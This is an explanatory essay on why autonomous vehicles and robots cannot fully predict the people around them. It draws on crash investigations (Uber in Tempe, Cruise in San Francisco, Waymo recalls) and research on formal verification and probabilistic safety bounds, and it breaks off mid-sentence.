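# Unpredictable people and deliberate tampering in the surroundings of autonomous vehicles and robots

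## What autonomous machines have to assume about the people around them

An autonomous vehicle or robot senses its surroundings and chooses its movements without a person steering it from moment to moment. For decades, factory robots worked behind fences that kept people out of their path. A driverless taxi works on public streets, where what happens to it depends largely on pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, road workers and police officers. These people and their intentions are part of the machine's *environment*, which is everything outside the machine that affects what happens to it. No designer can list in advance everything these people might do, so any promise about the machine's behaviour depends on assumptions about them.

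Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. It grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from a couple of markets to 15, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Teenagers may now ride alone in eight of its service areas, and its rivals Motional, Tesla and Zoox are expanding too. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Wheeled delivery robots share pavements with pedestrians. Humanoid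 robots work mostly in factories and warehouses, where an employer can still decide who comes near them.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Driving software repeats a sequence many times a second: it senses objects, classifies them, forecasts where they will go, plans a path and then steers or brakes. One crash shows this sequence unusually well because investigators obtained the car's data. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, with a human operator in the driver's seat, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

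The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. These sensors detect a person only if the person returns a clear enough signal and nothing blocks it. Both conditions were met in Tempe, where the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later.

The software did worse at classification. It sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which assumes that each person it meets will fit one of those labels and keep it. A woman walking beside a bicycle apparently didn't fit that assumption. The software first labeled her "vehicle", switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, without ever labeling her "pedestrian".

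The software forecast an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal, although the software could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Each change of label also erased the object's tracking history. So the forecast for the woman kept switching between standing still and travelling along the neighbouring lane, while she was actually crossing. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

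The planner relied on the mistaken forecast. With 1.5 seconds left, it set a course to the right of an object that was forecast to stay still. Three tenths of a second later, the new forecast placed a bicycle directly in the car's path, and the planned course around it was no longer possible.

Uber's engineers had limited both the force of automatic braking, to 7 metres per second squared, and how fast it could build up. In an emergency the software also delayed braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and to let the operator take over. The delay relied on the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. After that second the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it struck the woman.

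A correct forecast 3.9 seconds before the crash would have left the car ample room to stop. It was then 74 metres from the point of impact, and at 44.8 mph it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's own braking limits. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and the woman's crossing among the contributing factors. But in *Considering human/machine interactions*, their guidance for the car industry, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn that failures usually blamed on human error may stem from wrong design assumptions, and the Tempe crash fits that description fairly well. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

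Newer systems learn much more of the sequence from data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar signals, and another, a model trained on images and language, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks those paths. The old steps are still recognisable, but the assumptions are harder to find. Uber's engineers could have looked up the rule about crosswalks, whereas a learned forecaster depends on future pedestrians behaving like the recorded ones in ways that nobody has listed.

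### System, environment, property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, frame the problem in terms of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically whether a system meets its specification. A verifier takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ, and determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does not, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails.

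As an example, let S be a robot that rolls down a hospital corridor at 1 metre per second. Its sensor detects anyone within 3 metres ahead. The brakes come on half a second after a detection and slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared. Φ is the property that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. E is the assumption that people approach at no more than 2 metres per second, a very brisk walk, and that nothing hides them from the sensor.

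Write v for the robot's speed, τ for the delay, b for the braking rate and w for the highest speed at which a person approaches. The robot is safe if its sensor reaches at least

d = vτ + v²/(2b) + w(τ + v/b).

The first two terms add up to the distance the robot rolls before it stops, which is 0.75 metres here. The last term is the distance a person can cover in the same second, which is 2 metres. The total of 2.75 metres is within the sensor's range, so the answer is yes.

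If a nurse runs towards the robot at 4 metres per second, the formula requires a detection range of 4.75 metres, but the sensor's range is 3 metres. They collide about 0.6 seconds after the detection, with the robot still moving at 0.8 metres per second. The proof is correct, but it covers only corridors where nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second. It also doesn't cover a visitor who steps out of a doorway one metre ahead, or a child who hangs a coat over the sensor.

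Enlarging E increases the range the robot needs. If E includes people sprinting at 10 metres per second, the required range grows to 10.75 metres, and a robot that brakes for anyone within that distance will hardly move on a busy ward. If E sets no limit on speed, no range is enough. Seshia and colleagues see the same difficulty on the road. Engineers who verify device drivers can use an E that includes more behaviour than could really occur, because the boundary between the device driver and everything else is well defined. In rush-hour traffic, such an E is likely to produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless, and it may be impossible even to name all the variables that belong in the model.

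Seshia and colleagues suggest that designers work out which assumptions about E are enough to ensure Φ, keep them as weak as possible, and choose ones that the machine can check while it runs. The corridor robot, for example, could measure how fast people approach. This would not protect the nurse, because a robot that first detects her at 3 metres no longer has the room it needs. Such a monitor is most useful when it can detect a broken assumption early. As of 2017, they had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

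A proof of this sort provides a *behavioural guarantee*, a statement that a machine will keep to a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules meant to ensure that a vehicle never causes a crash, has this form and assumes limits on what other road users do. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) states more generally that a safety argument for a system is useful only in its intended context, and includes in that context the threat model, meaning the attacks that the designers considered.

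### Operating domains and open contexts

Designers can shrink E by choosing where the machine goes. The *operational design domain* is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions they built it for. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, includes both static and dynamic attributes in the domain, under the top-level headings of scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Uber's domain in Tempe covered routes it had already mapped, on urban and rural roads but not highways, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow.

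The woman with the bicycle was inside that domain. A domain can specify that pedestrians will be on a street at night, but not what they will do there.

Domains also change. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew its freeway rides everywhere else too. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported the two incidents behind the ban. Three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, where nobody was hurt, and a day later another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding traffic back. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo had known about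 the problem for months, having paused freeway service in May, recalled vehicles in June and resumed service in July. In both November incidents the freeway was inside the domain, but people had temporarily changed what a driver was supposed to do on it.

An *open context* is an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, argue that public roads are one because they have infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, and because they keep developing after the product's release. A machine can therefore pass every check against its specification and still fail at its purpose, because the specification had to leave things out. More testing helps, but it can't cover everything. Waymo (2026) generates simulated encounters with an elephant, a car-sized tumbleweed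 and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and each scene covers only one of endlessly many possible surprises. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) concludes that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never remove it, so they have to keep monitoring their vehicles in the field.

A machine that predicts what people will do faces two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is variation that remains even when the probabilities are known. Suppose long observation of one crossing shows that 70 per cent of the people who stop at the kerb wait for an approaching car and 30 per cent cross. Even if those figures are exact, the next person could do either. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge. It is large if the observers have seen only three people at that crossing after dark, and further observation reduces it. It also covers situations that the designer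 never considered, which are harder to handle because a model has no probability, high or low, for an event that it does not include.

The line between the two depends on what the machine can measure. A camera that detects where a pedestrian is looking might make some of that 70–30 split predictable.

### Accident, misuse and attack

People can also break an assumption for different reasons. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, according to the company's statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Waymo said its own model showed that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison is for "this same situation",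 so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Either way, this was an accident, since the child was trying to get to school and did not mean to interfere with the car.

Stepping off the kerb because an autonomous car will stop is a form of *misuse*. A teenager who does this relies on the car working correctly and uses its caution for a purpose its designers did not intend. The car still avoids hitting pedestrians, but the passenger's journey suffers. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a poll in which human drivers expected to "bully" automated cars, which they assumed were prudent and law-abiding. The poll measures only what drivers think they would do, but their motive is easy to understand.

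In an *attack*, someone wants the machine to go wrong. *Tampering* means deliberately interfering with a machine, its inputs or its surroundings so that it behaves wrongly, for example by altering a road sign so that a car's software misreads it. An *adversary* is a person or program that chooses its actions to make the machine fail.

A running child, a bored teenager and someone trying to force a crash look much the same to a car's sensors as they enter the road, but their motives matter a great deal to the designer. How often children run out near a school does not depend on the car's software, so past counts are some guide to the future. Teenagers will step out more often once they learn that the car stops for them. An adversary will run if they know that the corridor robot was proved safe only around people who walk.

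## Why people's actions cannot be fully specified at design time

Most people who break a designer's assumptions do so unintentionally, while crossing a road, directing traffic or driving home. A designer cannot describe their behaviour completely, because no model of a public road contains every variable that affects what people do, and because people in the same circumstances do not always do the same thing.

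### Variables nobody put in the model

The woman who died in Tempe stepped into the road from a wide median. The NTSB noted that bricks in the median formed an X and looked like a footpath, although four signs there told people not to cross. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, presumably because it thought the bricks encouraged people to cross. A driving map typically records lanes, kerbs and crosswalks. A forecaster could learn that decorative paving brings pedestrians into the road only if someone added the paving to the map or collected enough recordings of such places. The NTSB also thought that drugs might have impaired the woman's perception and judgment, and no sensor on a car measures such impairment.

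But at least part of the crash was foreseeable. Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and the NTSB faulted the company for not adequately managing the "anticipated safety risk" of its software's limits.

People cross roads between crosswalks every day, so Uber could have written a rule for jaywalkers but didn't. Behaviour that designers haven't thought of is a harder problem, because each rule covers only a variable that somebody has already identified.

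### From past positions to weighted paths

Even a complete list of variables would leave people's intentions hidden. If two people stand at the same kerb facing the same way, one waiting for a bus and the other about to cross, a camera for the moment records nearly the same thing for both. Driving software therefore forecasts several futures for each person and weights each one.

A typical forecaster receives the recent positions, speeds and headings of every road user that the car is tracking, often ten readings a second for the past second. It also receives the map, as a set of short line segments, and the state of any traffic lights. A neural network combines all this into a numerical summary of each road user's situation, which reflects who is near whom and which lanes lead where. From that summary it generates a fixed number of paths, commonly six, each of them a series of positions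 over the next few seconds. Written as a formula, the forecast is

p(y | x) = π₁N(y; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(y; μ₂, σ₂) + … + π₆N(y; μ₆, σ₆).

Here x is the recorded past together with the map, and y is the path the person will take. Each μ is one predicted path, and N is a bell curve around it whose width σ allows for small deviations. The weights π add up to one.

Engineers train the network on recordings in which the person's later positions are known. In a common method, the training program finds which of the six predicted paths came closest to the person's actual path, moves it closer still and raises its weight. It doesn't change the shape of the other five. If it corrected all six, they would drift towards an average. For a person who might either wait at the kerb or cross the road, the average path could end with them standing in the middle of a lane.

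Suppose the forecaster gives the person at the kerb a weight of 0.70 for waiting, 0.22 for crossing straight, 0.06 for crossing diagonally and 0.02 for walking along the kerb, with negligible weight on the remaining two paths. The planner scores each of the car's possible manoeuvres against these paths and counts a collision more heavily the likelier the path is. Suppose the person then steps out, drops a phone, turns back and crouches in the lane to pick it up.

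That path is not on the list, and the weights of the listed paths already add up to one, so no probability is left for any other path. The bell curves extend only a little way beyond the listed paths. With a width of half a metre, a spot four metres from the nearest path is eight widths out, where the curve has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁴ of its peak, so the planner in effect treats that spot as empty.

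A path missing from the forecast often does no harm, because the forecaster runs again a fraction of a second later, and after a few more readings its forecasts usually move closer to what the person is doing. But the car loses time to react, and at 30 mph it travels 6.7 metres in every half-second that its forecast stays wrong. That matters little when the person is 80 metres away but a great deal when they are 10 metres away. The network is also more likely to leave out unusual movements, because recordings rarely contain them and training rewards a low average error.

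Ten road users with six possible paths each can move in about 60 million combinations, far more than a planner can examine. Some forecasting systems therefore predict a limited number of combined scenes. Others predict each road user separately, and the planner compares each path with the car's own. A planner that checks only for conflicts with its own car will miss a crash about to happen between two other road users, even when their predicted paths cross.

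### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A crash of this kind on the evening of 2 October 2023 involved an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a partly redacted technical analysis.

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian entered that crosswalk against the signal, 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car's software had been tracking her for half a minute and correctly predicted that she would clear its lane before the car arrived. But during the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Koopman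 points out that California's road rules require drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first. Within a second, the software had stopped tracking her reliably and was detecting her only intermittently.

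The impact sent her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. Nobody could have predicted that movement from her intentions. Some Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They have a point about the forecast, but the car no longer needed one once she was in its lane. According to the technical analysis, it would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Instead it sped up slightly, sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A cruder check finally triggered the braking when it detected that something occupied the road ahead and treated it as a possible person.

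Koopman adds that there were warning signs earlier. A person had stopped in live traffic one lane away, and she might just as easily have run back across the car's path to the pavement. At least some human drivers would have slowed down or steered away. A designer can write a rule to slow down near someone stranded in the road without foreseeing that a person might fly off another car's bonnet.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had wrongly classified the event as a side impact and began pulling over to the side of the road, a manoeuvre Cruise had designed to make such situations safer. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped because its wheels were slipping. The side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified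 them as part of a person. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over.

The technical analysis identified no hardware or software fault as the cause. As far as the investigators could tell, the components worked as Cruise had built them to, but in a situation the design did not cover. Koopman proposes that a car should wait for a human's permission to move if it has recently tracked a person, has evidence of a collision and has then lost track of the person. Under this rule, the car only has to detect that it has lost track of the person, not predict where the person went.

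### New behaviour, and signals that someone has to interpret

Traffic also changes after engineers have collected their recordings. Shared electric scooters spread through American cities within months in 2018. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but can travel at 15 mph, about five times walking pace, and moves between the road and the pavement. A forecaster trained before then would have had few examples to learn from, and labeling the rider as either a "pedestrian" or a "bicyclist" would have been wrong some of the time. New recordings fix the problem for scooters, but engineers can collect them only after scooters are in use.

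Some human behaviour is well established but still new to the machine. In November 2026, a Waymo car on a Californian freeway met a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The car tried to pass the police vehicles and briefly drove onto the shoulder to do so, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls meeting such a roadblock soon after moving to California and not knowing what it was. Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind the police, reasonably guessing that an officer swerving about with lights on does not want anyone to overtake. That guess relied on a general understanding of police officers, which no list of traffic manoeuvres contains.

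Gestures are harder still, because their meaning depends on more than the movement. A raised palm can mean "stop", "hello" or "thank you", and an order to stop still applies after the officer lowers the hand. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives the fullest press account of what the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

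So the car had interpreted the gesture correctly, but TecnoAndroid concludes that the software did not retain the order once the officer was out of view. Waymo began releasing a software update in mid-September. It finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

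The right rule is not obvious. If a car holds its position until the same officer waves it on, it will block the junction when the officer walks away or a colleague takes over. If the order expires after a set number of seconds, the crash will happen again when the queue of lorries is long enough. Human drivers judge what the officer is trying to achieve, and they sometimes get it wrong too. Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

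Waymo's cars had already shown a similar fault with a signal that is much easier to define. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove on before the lights were off or the arm was folded away. Waymo also told the regulator that it had designed its cars not to hold up buses, an aim that may have conflicted with waiting for the signals to end. The software remedy doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether it had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

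Asking a person to interpret the scene does not remove the problem either. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) took this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings, which also recorded that five other vehicles passed the bus. A forecasting model trained on that street's traffic would have learned that drivers often pass stopped school buses.

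### People react to the way the car drives

Some of people's unpredictable behaviour depends on the car, because they respond to what it does. This matters for testing, since engineers would rather find bad behaviour in a simulator than on a street.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that a simulator can't settle whether a self-driving car is safe. The paper introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and came from Mobileye, a company that supplies driving technology to carmakers. It uses the term "driving policy" for the rule that turns what a car senses into actions. Suppose engineers test a policy π both on the road and in a simulator, and the real probability of an accident, p, differs from the simulated probability, p̂, by less than 10⁻⁹. The simulator would be very accurate by ordinary standards.

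The engineers then replace π with a new policy, π′. With a probability of 10⁻⁸, the new policy makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old policy never made that move, so nobody has seen how drivers react to it, and the simulator may well not include that reaction. If so, the simulator underestimates the risk of π′ by 10⁻⁸, ten times the error the engineers thought they had ruled out, even though it is still perfectly accurate for π.

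Traffic recordings show how people responded to the vehicles that were there. The crudest simulators replay these recordings exactly, so if the test car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded vehicle behind drives into it. Better simulators use artificial drivers with goals and reaction times, which can respond plausibly, by braking or swerving, to moves that no recording contains. But checking whether real drivers respond the same way requires making those moves among real drivers, in the kind of road test the simulator was supposed to replace.

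Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a simulator's accuracy for one driving policy does not guarantee its accuracy for another, but they do not show how often simulators go wrong in practice. An update that makes braking slightly smoother will probably provoke few new reactions, so a simulator that was accurate for the old version is still decent evidence about the new one. It is weaker evidence if the update makes the car stop in places where human drivers don't, because people are more likely to react in new ways. The argument applies much less to sensing. What a lidar records of a pedestrian depends only slightly on the driving policy, so engineers can test detection on stored data, as the three researchers recommend.

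A crash in Denver illustrates this sort of reaction. A Waymo car slowed and stopped on a busy street for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, where there was no stop sign, signal or marked crosswalk. The driver of the van behind, who had never been near a Waymo before, stopped in time and honked. Another driver then hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Two people suffered minor injuries, and the police cited the driver who had failed to stop, according to CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*. Waymo said the pedestrian then crossed safely.

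The car behaved considerately, and the legal fault apparently lay with a human. Even so, a simulator built from recordings of human drivers would contain few examples of how the traffic behind reacts to such a stop, because human drivers seldom stop for someone still on the kerb. Those reactions would also soon change as Denver drivers get used to cars that stop like this. Pedestrians will get used to them too, and some will start to take advantage of it.

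### What regularity in the aggregate is good for

People are quite predictable in large numbers. Insurers set prices and engineers time traffic lights without knowing what any one driver will do. At the crossing described earlier, 30 per cent of the people who stop at the kerb then step out in front of an approaching car. If they decide independently, the number who step out in 10,000 encounters will nearly always be within about 90 of 3,000.

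Waymo's safety record is the best evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people without a full specification of human behaviour. The company estimates that up to the end of 2025 its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light.

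Figures like these are a sound guide to decisions about many encounters. A regulator can use them to judge whether a service reduces injuries overall, and a company can use them to choose streets and hours, decide how many remote assistants to employ, or pick which situations to test first. They also help inside the car, where a forecaster's weights are a kind of aggregate. A car that gave every pedestrian an equal chance of waiting and of leaping into the road would drive worse than one that used the usual proportions.

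A planner cannot safely assume from statistics about past behaviour that the next person will do what most people do. If 70 per cent of 10,000 people wait at a crossing, a car that assumes everyone will wait is wrong about 3,000 of them. The car has to leave room for the less likely choice every time it approaches, and a more exact estimate of the 30 per cent does not reduce the room it needs.

Crash statistics also have the weakness that they reflect how human drivers respond to pedestrians, and an automated car may respond differently. The road in Tempe is an example. Some 16,800 vehicles a day drove north on it. At the NTSB's request, the city counted people on a 500-foot stretch for 24 hours and found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, though a nearby concert had probably raised the numbers that day. The area had no record of a pedestrian being killed or injured over ten years, so a ranking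 of roads by crash history would have placed this one among the safe ones. Most of the human drivers presumably slowed or swerved for a person in the road. Uber's car followed a different policy, so the record was no better a guide to its safety than a simulator validated for some other car.

Averages also rely on mistakes being largely independent. When one driver overlooks a police officer's signal, drivers in other cities are no more likely to do the same. But the cars in a fleet share software, so a gap in the design is present in all of them at once. Waymo reported 11 incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. None caused a collision or an injury, so they did not appear in the injury statistics, although California's regulator considered the fault serious enough to ban the cars from the state's freeways.

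Understanding AI also describes a Waymo car that took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. It was not approved for freeway driving, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes, four vehicles drove around it without trouble. The fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Knowing that most drivers can get around a stationary car is useful for estimating delays, but whoever decides that a car in difficulty should stop in a traffic lane must also plan for the drivers who fail to get around it safely.

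## Why probability limits on human behaviour fail for rare events

A designer who cannot list everything people might do can still try to measure how often they do something the software did not predict. The designer can then promise that people will only very rarely leave the region the software predicts for them. The value of that promise depends on how rare these departures must be and on whether anyone can measure a frequency that low.

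### A region, a plan and a small number

Take a pedestrian walking beside the road. For each moment of the next ten seconds, the software draws a circle around the spot where it expects her to be. Together the circles form a tube through space and time. The designer makes the tube wide enough that her real path stays inside it with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number. The planner then picks a path for the car that stays outside the tube. If the car follows its plan, it can hit her only if she leaves the tube, so

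P(collision) ≤ P(she leaves the tube) ≤ δ.

Because δ applies to each ten-second window, even a seemingly strict δ of 0.001 allows an event once in 1,000 windows on average, or about every 2.8 hours of driving. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the average wait is a billion seconds, or about 278,000 hours, which is nearly 32 years of nonstop driving for one car. If all 4,488 of Waymo's cars drove at once, they would drive that many hours in about two and a half days.

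Most of these violations would not lead to crashes, since a person who leaves the tube may walk away from the car, and the software makes a new forecast long before the ten seconds are over. But δ applies to each person separately, so with twenty people near the car, the chance that at least one leaves their tube can be up to twenty times as high.

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that machines moving among people need a δ below 10⁻⁸. They estimate from US crash data that human drivers already achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷. The lowest δ they found in published work on safe planning was 0.001, and several methods went no lower than 0.01 or 0.05.

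### The highway experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the same methods could reach much lower values. They used highD, a set of vehicle paths recorded by drones above German motorways, and cut it into ten-second pieces. Each model received the first two seconds of a driver's path, along with the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and had to produce a region for where the driver went next.

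The test was deliberately easy. Every test driver had close matches in the training data, meaning drivers in similar traffic who stayed within two feet of the same path for the first two seconds, so no model faced an unfamiliar situation. The models were also given each driver's target lane, which a real car can only guess. Errors counted only if they came within two seconds, on the grounds that a real planner would have made a new forecast by then. These conditions removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty was largely aleatoric, because similar drivers in similar traffic did different things.

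The most common kind of model fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to the training paths. Cheng and colleagues compared how often drivers left the model's predicted region with how often the model predicted they would. The two agreed reasonably well down to a δ of about 0.01, but below that the model was badly wrong. Across the models they tested, the predicted probability of rare events was often off by several orders of magnitude.

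An invented example shows how an error that large can arise. Suppose drivers normally stay within about 0.3 metres of the middle of their lane, but one in 10,000 swerves by 3 metres. The swerves are too rare to widen the fitted bell curve noticeably, so a 3-metre swerve is ten standard deviations from the centre. The curve gives it a probability of about 10⁻²³, when the true figure is 10⁻⁴. More recordings don't fix this, because the curve has the wrong shape. Cheng and colleagues found the same with artificial data. When they added symmetric but uneven noise to a bell curve, violations were about ten times as common as the fitted model predicted, and extra training data made no difference.

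Mixing two, three or four bell curves, as the forecaster described earlier does with six, did not improve the results at low δ either. Widening the tube to five widths on either side, which corresponds to a δ of roughly 10⁻⁷, made it spill into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive alongside. The planner would have had to avoid space that the driver almost never used, and the probability assigned to the tube would still have been unreliable.

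Another approach, quantile regression, assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It fits the smallest tube that contains a fraction 1 − δ of the recorded paths. This method did much better than the bell curve for δ above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that, because hardly any recorded paths lie outside the tube when δ is small. Engineers need about a million examples to see a one-in-a-million event even once, and many more to estimate its frequency.

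Cheng and colleagues then measured how much more data would help. They found the smallest δ at which predicted and observed violations roughly agreed, and repeated this with larger and larger training sets. Each tenfold increase in data made δ almost exactly ten times smaller. Extrapolating this trend to a δ of 10⁻⁸ gives a requirement of trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and lorries in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come to about 0.44 billion kilometres, so even one trillion kilometres is about 2,300 times as far. A robotaxi records many other road users at once, so it collects more data than its own mileage suggests, but it would have to record thousands of useful paths at a time to reach trillions of kilometres.

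The experiment has limits of its own. It concerns drivers on motorways and measured nothing about pedestrians, who have no lanes and can stop or turn round within a step. I would be surprising if pedestrians turned out to be easier to predict at these odds, though they are at least slower. The estimate also extends a trend far beyond the range of the data. Cheng and colleagues support it with a theorem from learning theory, which gives a minimum number of examples, N, of the order of

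(1/δ) ln(1/δ) + V/δ,

where V measures how flexible the model is. That minimum holds for a learner facing the worst possible distribution. A designer who knows something about human behaviour beforehand might get by with less.

Engineers usually reach very small failure rates by combining independent parts. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a lidar module and a camera module that each locate an obstacle with an error probability of 10⁻⁴. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only once in 10⁸ cases. Two forecasters watching the same pedestrian don't have this independence, because if she looks as though she will wait and then runs, she will probably surprise both.

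Cheng and colleagues propose rules of interaction instead, such as that a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. A planner could treat such a rule as a firm limit on what others do and use learned forecasts within that limit. This replaces a probability that cannot be measured with an assumption about conduct that someone has to justify.

### Conformal prediction when people react

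Much of the work since 2021 relies on *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets the size of the tube around a predicted path from past errors and assumes no particular distribution. Engineers take K recorded encounters that they did not use for training and measure the largest distance between the predicted path and the real path in each. They sort these distances from smallest to largest and use the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the radius of the tube. With 999 encounters and a δ of 0.1, that is the 900th. If the next encounter comes from the same pool as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls within the radius at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even for a poor forecaster, although the tube will be wide.

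The method is still limited by the shortage of data. In the version in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025), the radius is infinite whenever the required position is greater than K, the number of recorded encounters, which happens if K is less than 1/δ − 1. A δ of 10⁻⁸ therefore requires about 100 million recorded encounters. With fewer, the only region that meets the guarantee is the entire street.

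The 90 per cent is also an average over everyone the car meets. If one encounter in ten involves a running child, the tube could be wrong about every one of those children and still meet its target.

Probability limits also assume that the new encounter is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling it in among them would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails when people react to the car. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car don't represent what they do when the car accelerates. The problem is circular, because the radius shapes the car's plan, the plan changes how people move, and their movements determine what the radius should have been.

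Their solution is to change the car's behaviour in stages and add a margin at each one. After running the current plan many times, they compute the radius q that would have been right for it. The radius for the next plan is

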